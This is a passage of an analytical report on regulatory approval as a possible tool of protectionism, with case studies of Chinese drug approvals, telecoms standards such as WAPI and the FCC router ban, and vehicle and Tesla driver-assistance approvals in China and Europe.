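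The evidence that China delayed foreign drugs to protect its own industry is mixed. The extra requirements applied to drugs made outside mainland China, whoever owned them, which gave foreign companies a reason to build factories in China. But domestic drugs spent longer in review than imported ones, a median of 34.1 months against 10.0 in 2014–2016, which would be strange if the aim was to protect domestic firms. Su and colleagues suggest that the gap arose partly because the agency inspected domestic factories before approval and rarely inspected foreign ones. There was also little domestic innovation to protect, since two-thirds of the new drugs that China approved between 2011 and 2021 were imports. Chinese makers of older medicines may still have gained from the late arrival of newer ones.

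As in Japan, the medical reason for requiring local trials was that patients might respond differently. The agency also worried about the quality of trial data, and in 2015 it made companies re-examine the data behind 1,622 applications to deter fraud. That worry is hard to reconcile with requiring foreign companies to repeat their trials in China, where the agency had evidently found the data unreliable.

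The government began its reforms in August 2015. The agency hired more reviewers and, in 2016, introduced priority review for important drugs. In June 2017 it joined the international body that harmonizes technical requirements for medicines, and in October it dropped the special restrictions on imported drugs. It had cleared the backlog by the end of that year. In 2018 it published a guideline on accepting foreign trial data and gave itself 60 working days to decide whether a trial could start. The median time from application to approval fell from 31.5 months in 2014–2016 to 15.4 months in 2017–2021.

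The lag fell much less. Su and colleagues found a median lag of 5.0 years for imported drugs in 2017–2021, almost the same as in 2011–2013. *Regulatory reforms and the impact on overseas new drug accessibility in China* (Tang and Yang, 2026) covers 361 foreign drugs, whose median lag behind US approval fell from 1,442 days for those China approved in 2010–2017 to 1,188 days for those it approved in 2018–2025. These figures probably understate the effect of the reforms, which let in old drugs as well as new ones. A drug that went on sale in America in 2008 and in China in 2018 counts as a ten-year lag, even if the Chinese agency reviewed it in nine months.

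Much of the improvement came before review began. Zhu and Zhang estimate that priority review and the flexible evidence rules that came with it cut the delay behind the United States by 1,157 days, about 1,037 of them because companies applied sooner. The estimate is very uncertain because the comparison relies on small matched groups of drugs from before the reform, and the margin of error runs from about one month to six years. But the result fits the old rules, under which a company that expected to repeat its trials and then wait in a queue had little reason to apply early.

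Tang and Yang also compared lags according to the evidence that companies used, for drugs that China approved between 2018 and 2025.

| Main evidence for Chinese approval | Median lag behind US approval |
|---|---|
| Global trial that included China | 738 days (2.0 years) |
| Foreign trials only | 1,069 days (2.9 years) |
| Foreign trials plus a Chinese bridging study | 1,290 days (3.5 years) |
| Additional Chinese trials | 2,066 days (5.7 years) |

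Drugs that needed additional Chinese trials arrived 3.6 years later than those whose global trials had included China. Local trials did not cause all of that gap, because some companies had finished developing their drugs before they thought about China and would have been late under any rule.

When the agency could choose, it often approved foreign drugs without a separate Chinese trial. Of the 279 foreign drugs that it approved between 2018 and 2025, it accepted foreign trials alone for 94 and global trials that included China for another 103. It therefore waived the separate trial for 71 per cent of these drugs. The requirement had once applied to nearly all foreign drugs, which suggests that the old rule was far broader than the medical reason for it justified. That reason may still have had some merit, since more than half of the drugs accepted on foreign trials alone treated rare diseases,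 for which patients have few alternatives and a local trial is hard to fill. Tang and Yang also studied approvals, not what happened to patients afterwards.

### The BioNTech vaccine

Even after the reforms, BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine did not win approval for general use in mainland China. In March 2020 the German company and Fosun, a Shanghai drug company, agreed to develop and sell the vaccine in mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan (BioNTech 2022). Pfizer sold the same vaccine in most of the world. It used mRNA to instruct cells to make a piece of the virus. Hong Kong approved it in January 2021.

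The BioNTech vaccine came close to approval in mainland China. Chinese regulators had completed their review by July 2021, according to a Caixin report cited in *1.4 billion doses later, China is realizing it may need mRNA COVID* (McGregor, 2021), and Fosun had already bought 100 million doses. The Japan Times (2021) explained at the end of August that, if only the administrative step remained, the regulator would usually decide within 20 days and issue the certificate within another ten. The vaccine never received general approval. In December 2022 China allowed it for German nationals living there, making it the first foreign COVID-19 vaccine with any approval on the mainland, according to Fortune (2022). Domestic vaccines had a much easier path. Su and colleagues count four COVID-19 vaccines that China approved in 2021 through an emergency procedure outside the usual timetable, and all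 four must have been domestic, since no foreign one had been approved by then.

The regulator does not seem to have published a medical reason for holding back BioNTech's vaccine. A lack of Chinese data is unlikely to be the reason, since Fosun had run a trial in China. Caution about a new technology is more plausible, and the treatment of Chinese mRNA vaccines partly supports it. Indonesia, not China, was the first country to approve one, made by Walvax, in September 2022. But in March 2023 China cleared an mRNA vaccine from the Chinese company CSPC for emergency use (Zhang, 2023, *China greenlights CSPC's mRNA COVID-19 vaccine for emergency use*). By then, enormous numbers of people around the world had received BioNTech's vaccine, giving it a much longer safety record than CSPC's. If mRNA itself had been the concern, China should have approved BioNTech's vaccine no later than CSPC's.

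Journalists suspected protectionism early on. Fortune (2021) suggested that Beijing might see a foreign vaccine as a threat to Chinese competitors. BNN Bloomberg later reported that officials had let Walvax test its vaccine as a booster while Fosun was still waiting for approval, and connected this to President Xi Jinping's nationalist agenda. Both outlets were inferring motive, although the order of events fits their explanations better than it fits medical caution. National pride may have mattered more than sales. The delay also hurt Fosun, a Chinese company, so if this was industrial policy, officials were favoring some domestic firms over another.

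The wait was expensive for Fosun. In 2021 it sold over 20 million doses, worth $157 million, in Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, according to ChinaBio Today's *Fosun Sells $157 Million of COVID-19 Vaccine* (2022). By July of that year China had given 1.4 billion doses of other vaccines, and vaccinated people are customers only for boosters. Although a pandemic vaccine is a medicine, its sales fade almost as quickly as those of the hypothetical product with a six-month half-life.

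### Approval in China in 2025 and 2026

The BioNTech case was unusual. China's drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA), approved 120 new drugs in 2025, according to Valencia's *2025 NMPA Approvals*. Domestic companies developed 63 of them and foreign companies 57, and Valencia calls 2025 the first year in which domestic drugs led. Su and colleagues had found a domestic lead in 2021, but they counted by place of manufacture, so a foreign drug made in a Chinese factory counted as domestic. The number of foreign drugs approved also rose slightly in 2025, so the domestic lead did not come from a drop in foreign approvals.

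Other counts give home firms a much larger share. China Daily reports that the agency approved 76 "innovative" drugs in 2025, and that domestic companies made about 80 per cent of the chemical ones and more than 90 per cent of the biological ones. *‘Systemic leap’: China’s drug innovation push yields bumper crop* (Zhang, 2026) reports that home-grown therapies made up 80 per cent of approvals in the first half of 2026. The definition of "innovative" probably explains much of these shares, so they are not clear evidence of favouritism. Tang and Yang call a foreign drug innovative only if no authority abroad had approved it when the company applied in China. If officials use a similar definition, they leave out most foreign medicines, which companies usually launch elsewhere first.

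Foreign drugs do not appear to wait longer in review than domestic ones. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating cancer therapy review*, found that China's drug agency took a median of 289 days to review imported cancer drugs and 401 days to review domestic ones on its fast routes between 2005 and 2021. These medians are not adjusted for differences between the drugs, and foreign companies may bring only their proven drugs to China.

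Foreign drugs still reach China late, however. The 60 drugs and vaccines already on sale abroad that China approved in 2025 had a median first-approval year of 2019, according to BioCentury's *Global drugs that made the grade in China in 2025* (2026). That is a lag of about six years, and the agency's own review accounts for little more than one year of it if reviews still take as long as Tang and Yang found.

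*China outpaces the US in cancer approvals, lags behind on first approvals* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarizes a study of cancer drug approvals between 2020 and 2025, in which the FDA approved drugs a median of 164 days earlier than China's agency. China later approved 13 of the drugs that the FDA had approved first, while the FDA has approved none of the six that China approved first. This difference is not clear evidence of American protectionism, because the companies may not have applied to the FDA. The same caution applies to foreign drugs that are missing from China.

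China can now also be the first to approve a foreign company's drug. In July 2026 it approved a narcolepsy treatment from Japan's Takeda before the United States, Japan or Europe did (Zhang, 2026, *‘Historic breakthrough’: China approves novel drug ahead of US, Japan and Europe*). Before October 2017, a company that made such a drug abroad would normally have needed another country's approval before it could apply in China.

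Chinese officials now openly present fast approval as a way to build up the industry. In September 2026 Yang Sheng, deputy commissioner of the NMPA, announced that the agency had approved 59 innovative drugs so far that year. According to *China plans more support for pharma innovation* (2026), the government plans to speed up approvals further to upgrade the drug industry by 2030. The NMPA (2026) also says it wants companies to launch foreign drugs in China at the same time as elsewhere. Faster approval of drugs that are new to the world mostly helps Chinese companies, because they are the ones that usually launch in China first, but a foreign company can get the same benefit by launching there first too.

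## Tailored standards and conditional approval in telecoms

Makers of telephones and network equipment have often had to change their product, or give something up, before an authority would let them sell it. A foreign drug company may wait years for approval, but it can expect to sell the same drug. An authority can demand changes or concessions through a tailored standard, which is a technical requirement that domestic firms already meet or that depends on technology they control. It can also use conditional approval, which gives a firm permission in return for concessions such as taking a local partner, building a factory, or sharing source code or data.

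Telecoms regulators have a stronger security argument than most because networks carry private conversations, and a hostile supplier might be able to listen in or shut the networks down. That argument can justify a strict rule only if the rule would reduce the danger that officials cite.

### How the two mechanisms work

A tailored standard has an uncontroversial purpose, such as keeping wireless traffic private, that several technical designs could usually achieve. Officials choose the design that home firms already use and make it compulsory. The authority can then apply the standard honestly to every firm. Home firms submit their existing products, while foreign firms must redesign and retest theirs and sometimes run a separate production line for one country. If the design depends on a secret that home firms hold, foreign firms must also negotiate access with a competitor.

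A tailored standard can be precise. In the earlier model of a risk limit with a band around it, the band could have zero width, because officials used their discretion when they chose the standard. A refused applicant has little ground for appeal, since its product fails the test. The best sign of tailoring is that a looser requirement would serve the same purpose.

Conditional approval does depend on discretion in the individual case. The authority withholds approval, and the firm learns from officials, or guesses, what it could offer to win it. Once the firm makes the offer, the authority approves the product, often for a limited period so that the firm must keep its promise to win a renewal.

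How much the authority can extract depends on what else the firm could do. Suppose entering a market is worth $200 million to a firm. It could sue, but the case would take two years, it would have an even chance of winning, and by then entry would be worth only $100 million. Suing is therefore worth $50 million on average, before legal fees, and the firm should accept any condition that costs it less than $150 million. If a court would reliably order approval within a few weeks, the firm could turn down nearly everything. (The figures are invented.)

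Only some approval conditions address a real danger. Access to source code lets officials look for hidden functions, though the code may also reach rivals. A local factory protects supply if trade breaks down but does not address faulty software. A local partner rarely makes a product safer unless it controls something sensitive, such as encryption keys.

### Japanese telephone equipment

In the early 1980s, Nippon Telegraph and Telephone (NTT), a government-run corporation, owned Japan's telephone network. The United States had won formal access to the market for equipment that NTT's customers attached to the network, such as office switchboards. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated in a 1983 report that this market was worth about $1 billion a year.

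Even with formal access, a product still had to be certified. Japan had 30 technical standards for terminal equipment, which was approved by the Japan Approvals Institute for Terminal Equipment, whose members included representatives of NTT and Japanese electronics firms. An American manufacturer therefore needed approval from an institute in which its competitors had a say.

American pressure changed both. In 1985, with Congress threatening to retaliate against Japanese telecoms imports, President Reagan sent two envoys to Tokyo. The industry representatives resigned from the institute (Los Angeles Times, *Japan Offers U.S. a Chance to Be Heard*). Japan later agreed to drop, modify or clarify more than half of the 30 standards, which American industry sources said would let in their switchboards for combined voice and data for the first time (Los Angeles Times, *Japan Eases Standards on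 Phone Gear*). Japan also reported to its trading partners a wider Action Programme of 88 amendments to standards and import procedures, including accepting foreign test data and moving some products from government certification to self-certification, according to a document in the WTO archive.

Japan had a legitimate reason to certify equipment, because a faulty device can disturb the network or injure the people who repair it. American negotiators wanted the requirements to cover only those dangers. In an agreement published by the US government's Trade Compliance Center, Japan's telecoms ministry committed to limiting its requirements for one class of equipment to "no harm to the network". The ministry also had to issue the technical standards within seven days of authorizing a service, and to tell the institute to start applying them within another five, which left it little room to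 delay.

Japan gave up many standards, which suggests that it had not needed all of them to protect the network. This evidence is not conclusive, because some standards were only clarified and a government under threat may also give up useful rules. The standards were also not the only obstacle. American firms told GAO in 1988 that the agreements had led to fairer treatment, but most still found the Japanese market very difficult to enter.

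### WAPI and the 24 Chinese partners

China's WAPI standard went further than Japan's rules because foreign firms could not meet it on their own. WAPI is a method for encrypting wireless internet connections, an alternative to the security that engineers were developing internationally for Wi-Fi. In May 2003 China issued two standards that would make WAPI compulsory from 1 December, according to a timeline by Ann Rollins of the Information Technology Industry Council, an American trade association.

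The government disclosed the encryption algorithm only to selected Chinese manufacturers, including Huawei, ZTE and Legend (now Lenovo). In December 2003 it published the list of companies that foreign manufacturers would have to use as production partners. There were 24, according to iTnews' *China backs off WAPI deadline*. Foreign firms had no guarantee of finding a partner, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). Western chipmakers also feared having to share their most valuable designs with these partners, in a country where they did not expect the courts to protect them.

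The security argument for WAPI had some merit, because Wi-Fi's original encryption had well-known flaws. At an October conference, Stevenson-Yang (2004) listed WAPI among the Chinese standards that served "perceived security needs", and listed others as creating opportunities for Chinese vendors. At the same conference, Eastwood said that China had restricted the WAPI algorithm to give domestic vendors an edge.

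The two explanations are compatible, but security concerns explain only the demand for better encryption, not why foreign manufacturers had to go through 24 companies to get the algorithm. Having a Chinese competitor help make the chip does not make a user's connection safer, and keeping an algorithm secret prevents outside researchers from finding its flaws. If China had published the algorithm and let anyone implement it, Chinese users would have had the same protection, and foreign firms would have faced only the cost of a redesign.

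The industry first tried technical meetings with Chinese officials, who in November 2003 postponed the deadline to June 2004. Then Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced that they would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May. In March 2004 the US secretary of state, commerce secretary and trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice premiers. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that they called forced technology transfer incompatible with China's trade commitments and implicitly threatened a case at the World Trade Organization. In April China agreed to suspend compulsory WAPI indefinitely, according to the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR).

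China then tried to get WAPI adopted internationally. The standards body ISO rejected it in March 2006 in favour of the Wi-Fi design, and a Chinese delegation walked out of a later meeting in Prague, alleging "unfair treatment" (Updegrove 2006, *WAPI Standards War to Reach Washington (Again)*).

China had suspended WAPI as a compulsory standard, but officials could still enforce it through phone approvals. In 2009, the industry ministry began to approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The first iPhone that Apple officially sold in China, that same year, had no Wi-Fi. The new requirement was much milder than the original because phones could carry ordinary Wi-Fi alongside WAPI, so it added a feature without shutting out the international design.

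### The network access licence and the iPhone 6

The network access licence, which the ministry withheld from phones without WAPI, also gave the ministry leverage over individual companies. According to Dawn's *iPhone lacks 'key' licence in China* (2014), a phone needs three Chinese approvals: a certification for the Chinese market, an approval for wireless devices, and the network access licence. In September 2014 the iPhone 6 had the first two but not the third. Apple launched it in ten countries and regions on 19 September, but not in mainland China.

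The ministry granted the licence on 30 September, after Apple agreed to improve the security of users' personal details (*China clears way for Apple iPhone 6 sales* (2014)). The ministry's statement, quoted in the Macau Daily Times, said Apple had assured it that the company had never built a "backdoor" for any government and never would. The iPhone 6 went on sale in China on 17 October, four weeks late.

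In May 2014 the Chinese government had already announced that it would examine foreign technology for security flaws and bar products that failed, and in July state television accused Apple of threatening national security. During the wait, a former senior executive at China Mobile, the country's largest operator, gave Mobile World Live a more innocent explanation, that the phone's new contactless payment function took longer to review. This is plausible, but it does not explain the pledges.

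Apple had faced such delays before. The iPhone 4 and iPhone 5 each reached China about three months after the United States, according to Fortune (2014). The iPhone 5S and 5C were exceptions, because the ministry licensed them before Apple launched them. The wait for the iPhone 6 probably cost Apple little. If a phone's earning power halves every twelve months, a four-week delay costs about 5 per cent of its lifetime sales, and less if customers wait for it, as many iPhone buyers do.

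The pledge gave China little protection. A company that had built a backdoor would make the same promise as one that had not, and a later legal order from the company's own government might override it. Testing could give more protection, and Reuters reported that the ministry had carried out "rigorous security testing" (Mobile World Live). Still, a public promise would embarrass Apple if someone disproved it, and it let the ministry show that a powerful foreign firm had answered to Chinese regulators. Apple's use of Chinese AI models in 2026 may be a similar bargain in which Apple gives up more.

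### Huawei, ZTE and the Covered List

The United States objected to WAPI because China made foreign firms deal with local competitors in return for market access. The US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), now approves some foreign products only if their makers plan to manufacture in the United States.

Most electronic devices need an FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and the review normally concerns radio interference. A 2019 law added the Covered List, which names equipment that poses an "unacceptable risk" to national security. The FCC must list whatever the qualifying national security authorities tell it to and may not add equipment on its own initiative. It then refuses to authorize new models of the listed equipment.

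The FCC's Covered List began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies, including the network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE. In November 2022, after more than a year of public consultation, the FCC voted 4–0 to stop authorizing new Huawei and ZTE equipment. *The FCC Got the Router Ban Wrong. It Knew Better* (Wallsten 2026) describes how the consultation shaped the rules. The camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the radio maker Hytera posed different risks, so the FCC froze their applications until they documented safeguards. Congress provided $1.9 billion to help carriers remove the equipment they had already installed.

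The security case for restricting Huawei did not depend on finding a backdoor. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher who had supported the restrictions, points out in *The 'Covered List'* (2026) that telecoms equipment is designed to allow wiretapping. A carrier that buys it from a company under a hostile government's control takes a risk even if the company has done nothing wrong so far. The restriction fits the danger, since it removes the supplier that worries officials. It was poorly suited to favouring domestic firms, because Huawei's main rivals in mobile networks, Ericsson and Nokia, are Swedish and Finnish.

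The restriction had a gap, which was that sellers could go on importing older models. The FCC closed it in June 2026 by barring imports of nearly all equipment from companies listed in 2024 or earlier. Even so, carriers that still use the equipment need not replace it, according to FDD's *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026). (FDD, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, is a Washington security institute that supports the restrictions.)

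### From companies to whole categories

In December 2025 the FCC extended the list from named companies to a product category. Congress had ordered it to list the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel unless a national security agency cleared them within a year. No agency did, so both went onto the list by default, without a finding about their products. The FCC also listed all foreign-made drones and critical drone components. This followed a determination by an interagency body that officials did not name, according to the law firm Wiley's *In Unexpected, First-of-Its-Kind Action* (2025).

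The FCC (2025) announced the decision under a heading that included the phrase "Unleash American Drone Dominance". In its fact sheet, the agency warned that criminals, hostile foreign actors and terrorists could use drones, but they could use American drones as easily as Chinese ones. Officials had better reasons to worry that data would reach China or that Chinese manufacturers would cut off supplies. Neither concern explains why the list treats Canadian and Chinese drones alike, but a desire to build a domestic drone industry might.

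Consumer routers followed on 23 March 2026. The listing covers those "produced in a foreign country", and production includes design and development as well as manufacturing and assembly. A router designed in California and assembled in Vietnam therefore counts as foreign. Retailers can keep selling models that are already authorized.

The interagency body's reasons, which the FCC (2026) published in full, were that the United States depends on foreign factories for an essential product and that hackers have used foreign-made routers to attack Americans. The evidence for the hacking is solid. Officials cited advisories about Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, three hacking campaigns linked to the Chinese state, and a Microsoft report on password attacks through hijacked routers.

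This evidence shows that hackers exploit routers, but not that foreign-made routers are easier to exploit than American ones. That comparison would be difficult because there are almost no American-made routers, and no consumer router is wholly American-made, according to Hively (2026), in *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*. Wallsten adds that Volt Typhoon mainly attacked routers from two American companies, Cisco and Netgear, which had stopped issuing security updates for those models. A rule requiring companies to issue updates for longer would have addressed that weakness directly.

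The ban could even make router security worse. The FCC treats a software update as a change to the device, so a router that was authorized before being added to the list could lose its security updates. A waiver allows these updates until at least March 2027.

### A factory in return for approval

A company can avoid the router ban by obtaining a "Conditional Approval" from the Department of War (the Pentagon) or the Department of Homeland Security. Under the guidance annexed to the March determination, applicants must submit a "detailed, time-bound plan" for starting or increasing American production of the router. They must also justify making it abroad, describe their planned American investment over the next one to five years, and report progress every quarter. Approval lasts up to 18 months, and a company seeking an extension must list what it has achieved.

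The rest of the application covers ownership, directors' nationalities, the source of every component, and who controls the software updates. These answers could help officials spot a supplier under hostile influence, but the guidance does not require a security test, a promise to fix vulnerabilities or a minimum period of updates. Wallsten calls the process "industrial policy masquerading as a national security framework".

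The description fits the hacking argument better than the dependence argument. If war or an embargo stopped imports, a country with its own router factories would be better off. But the guidance sets no minimum for how much a company must make in America, so a plan to assemble imported parts might be enough, and those parts would stop arriving too. Factories will also take years to build, if companies build them at all. An analyst quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Domestic Manufacturing of Routers Unlikely in Near Term* doubted that manufacturers, with their thin margins, would even consider moving.

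The drone rules show most clearly that the condition concerns where a device is made. In July 2026 the Pentagon decided that its drone approvals would not expire as long as the manufacturer followed its plan for American production and passed updated vetting. If the manufacturer falls behind on the plan, the approval ends and the drone returns to the list (FCC, 2026). By law, each approval counts as a finding that the device poses no unacceptable risk. A drone could therefore be treated as a national security threat because its maker had not built a factory, even though the drone itself had not changed. That makes sense only if the threat is dependence on foreign production.

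The approval process also has most of the features that give an authority discretion. The test is whether a product poses "unacceptable risks", the departments can ask for more information at any time, and the guidance sets them no deadline. Their decisions are final unless they choose to change them. FCC chairman Brendan Carr described his agency's part as "more of a ministerial job". In *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight call the Covered List "brutally fast, flexible and hard to judicially unwind".

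### Who has received approval

By 9 September 2026 the Pentagon had approved routers from 21 companies, according to the FCC's list (2026). The first four were American: Netgear and Adtran on 14 April, then eero (owned by Amazon) and Calix. Finland's Nokia came next, in May. Most of the later ones are foreign, and about half of the 21 are Taiwanese, including ASUS, approved on 9 September. EnGenius has since been approved too, according to Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*.

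| Company | Home country | First router approval | Days after the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netgear | United States | 14 April 2026 | 22 |
| eero (Amazon) | United States | 22 April 2026 | 30 |
| Nokia | Finland | 15 May 2026 | 53 |
| SpaceX | United States | 27 July 2026 | 126 |
| ASUS | Taiwan | 9 September 2026 | 170 |

The order of approvals is consistent with the FCC favouring American companies, but the FCC does not publish application dates. American companies may have applied sooner, or may have found it easier to describe an American factory.

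Weaver suspects a different kind of favouritism, writing that "friends of the administration" can get exemptions. His example is Elon Musk's SpaceX, which builds satellite receivers in Vietnam. SpaceX did get its approval, but 16 other companies, including several from Taiwan and France, got theirs first. That does not rule out favouritism, but it offers little support for the charge. Weaver also has a stake in the rules, since he runs a company that develops low-cost drones.

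TP-Link, a router maker founded in China, is the most conspicuous absence from the public list of approvals, and *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) calls it a notable holdout. The list shows only approvals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company was refused, is still waiting or never applied. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the ban formally covers every foreign country, but that many people understand it as aimed at Chinese technology. The approvals so far fit that reading. If the aim is to keep out one Chinese supplier, the FCC's approach to Huawei would have achieved that with far less disruption. FDD says researchers have repeatedly linked TP-Link to cyberattacks on American networks, which would be a reason to restrict TP-Link but not Nokia.

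The broad ban does give the government a factory plan from every other manufacturer, which a ban on TP-Link alone would not. But the Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that the FCC's recent restrictions based on place of production could cost American companies and consumers about $4.4 billion over five years (Project DISCO). The association is a technology trade group that opposes the breadth of the restrictions, so its estimate may be high.

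In July 2026 the FCC also added foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels to the grid, and advanced robots, which according to Weaver include most robotic vacuum cleaners. FDD's *FCC Confronts Chinese-Produced Power Inverters and Robots* (2026) welcomed the decision as a protection for critical infrastructure. The security case is stronger for inverters than for vacuum cleaners, because remotely shutting down many inverters at once could disrupt a power grid.

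Netgear's approval expires on 1 October 2027. To renew it, the company must report what it has done to move production to the United States. Officials will then decide whether that is enough, without a published measure of how much progress they expect.

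## Vehicle approval, from safety rules to driving software

Carmakers' disputes with foreign regulators often start with a difference in procedure. The European Union and China require type approval, in which an authority approves a design before sale and the maker may then sell every car built to that design. The United States relies on self-certification for car safety.

Vehicle authorities now also judge AI software that drives a car under human supervision. Tesla sought permission for its system in China and Europe over roughly the same years, which allows a fairly close comparison of how two authorities treated one foreign AI product.

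### Safety rules as trade disputes

*Regulation (EU) 2018/858* governs the approval of all new vehicles in the European Union, and an ordinary approval from one member state is valid in all 27. The manufacturer chooses which national authority to approach and pays for its work. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, issues about 50,000 approvals a year for vehicles and components, although the Netherlands makes few cars.

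Differences in standards can keep a carmaker out of a market even when the authority acts promptly and the differences have no protectionist purpose. European rules require amber rear indicators, for example, while American rules also allow red ones. A car built for one market may be illegal in the other until its maker changes it, and a maker that expects to sell only a few thousand cars may not bother.

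American carmakers had this complaint about South Korea, where makers also certify their own cars, but to Korean standards. The two countries' trade agreement, in force since 2012, let each American maker sell up to 25,000 cars meeting only American safety standards there each year. A 2018 revision doubled the cap to 50,000, and in November 2025 South Korea agreed to abolish it. Japan, which uses type approval, agreed in its own 2025 deal to accept American-made, American-certified cars without further testing.

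Korean buyers' tastes seem to have held back American makers more than Korean standards did. If standards had been the main obstacle, American makers should have filled the first quota within a few years, but none had come close when the two governments doubled it.

The quota also affected software. When Tesla released its supervised driving system in South Korea in November 2025, it offered the system only on American-built cars, which could enter under American standards, and not on those built in Shanghai. The software poses much the same risk in either car, so the difference came from a trade agreement rather than a safety assessment.

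### Volkswagen and lenient home authorities

An authority can also favour home firms by treating them leniently. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognized an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Most were in Europe, where Germany's authority had approved many of them, but researchers noticed the discrepancy by testing cars on American roads.

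The American regulator had approved the cars too, since US law requires advance approval for emissions, though not for safety. But once it had doubts, it refused to certify the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company confessed. German officials could have applied the same pressure. They may have held back out of loyalty to the country's largest carmaker, or because European law relied on laboratory tests that were easy to cheat. Either way, other member states had to accept the German approvals.

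The EU then rewrote its type-approval law. A paper by the Council of the European Union (2017) on the final negotiations lists points to settle, including fines and a new recital on "defeat devices", the legal term for such software. The resulting regulation lets the European Commission test cars itself and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Tesla in China

Tesla's system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation. Tesla long sold it as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", or FSD.

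Tesla began preparing for approval of its driving software in China in 2021, when it opened a data centre in Shanghai to store Chinese drivers' data inside the country, according to Sina. In 2024 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted approval by the end of that year. In February 2025 Tesla released a less capable version for city streets, but soon suspended the rollout pending regulatory approval, according to AsiaOne's *Tesla rolls out assisted-driving upgrade in China in regulatory breakthrough* (2026).

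Musk told shareholders in November 2025 that Tesla had "partial approval" and expected full approval in February or March 2026. At Davos in January 2026 he still hoped for February, but in April Tesla's finance chief was aiming for the third quarter. In May Tesla renamed the product "Tesla Assisted Driving" in China at the regulators' request. On 4 December it began to install an upgrade that handles intersections and roundabouts.

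Even that success was limited, because the upgrade works only on cars with Tesla's newer computer and drivers must take over at motorway toll stations. TechNode's *Tesla begins FSD-based assisted-driving rollout in China* (2026) cautions that the rollout does not establish that Tesla has the broader approval Musk wants, and Musk said on 3 December that he hoped to get it later that month. A stricter mandatory national standard for driver assistance is due to apply from January 2027, so Tesla may soon have to satisfy officials again.

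Chinese competitors sold city-driving functions throughout the wait. *马斯克回应FSD入华进展* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, ranks companies by the number of cars fitted with city driving assistance in the first half of 2026. Huawei leads with more than 300,000, followed by Tesla and the Chinese software company Momenta with more than 200,000 each, and six more firms with over 100,000 each.

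Tesla's place in that ranking is odd, since its owners could not yet use the full city functions. Tesla sold 389,905 cars in China in the first ten months of 2026, roughly 234,000 every six months, so the ranking may count every Tesla sold. The ranking is better evidence of how widespread the rivals' hardware is than of how many people use it.

Tesla's ten-month sales fell 15 per cent from a year earlier, while China's electric car market shrank by 4.7 per cent. If Tesla's sales had fallen only as fast as the market, it would have sold about 437,000 cars, 47,000 more than it did. The missing software probably explains only part of that gap, because Tesla's rivals also had newer models and lower prices. Tesla's software package costs 64,000 yuan (about $9,500), while Chinese makers offer city driving on cars that cost around 150,000 yuan in total.

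Tesla released the upgrade 21 months after the first release. By the delay formula, a fast-ageing product would lose most of its sales in that time. But Tesla could keep selling cars in the meantime, and the software it released in December was newer than the software it had withheld.

### Europe's exemption for new technology

European rules already allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but Tesla also wanted approval for city streets. According to Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), Tesla's system also adapts its speed to the traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit, which existing rules do not allow.

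Tesla therefore applied under Article 39 of the type-approval regulation, which covers new technologies and new concepts. An applicant must explain why its technology is incompatible with existing rules and prove with test results that it ensures "at least an equivalent level of safety". This standard is vague because existing rules assume that the driver is holding the wheel and give no way to compare that with a driver who is only watching.

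The national authority may then grant a provisional approval, which is valid only in its own country unless other member states choose to accept it. Approval throughout the EU needs a decision by the Commission, after a vote by a committee of member states. At least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour.

A firm cannot keep the benefit of an exemption to itself for long. Once the Commission authorizes an exemption, it must adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which all manufacturers can use the technology. Another American company, Ford, used the procedure before Tesla, and RDW notes that it received an Article 39 approval for hands-free motorway driving.

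### The Dutch review

RDW granted Tesla a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after about 18 months of testing. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 3,000 hours of the agency's own testing and over 1,000 test runs, along with data from 1.8 million kilometres that cars had driven in Europe with the system. RDW also checked how Tesla collected and analysed its data, and now requires monthly instead of annual safety reports.

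RDW also reported in June that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system available and without "any relevant incidents". This is weak evidence about deaths. At the Dutch rate of roughly five deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, human drivers would average about 0.12 deaths over that distance, so even a system several times more dangerous would probably have caused none.

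Outsiders cannot check the stronger evidence because RDW will not publish it. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that RDW described the system in April as safer than other driver assistance systems and in June as "at least as safe", but gave no data for either claim. RDW says disclosure would reveal trade secrets. Oliver Carsten, a transport safety professor at the University of Leeds, saw no reason to withhold the test details.

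Tesla had pressed for this secrecy. In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a certain document, and said the company could not provide more information until the matter was settled. RDW says it makes its own decisions about confidentiality.

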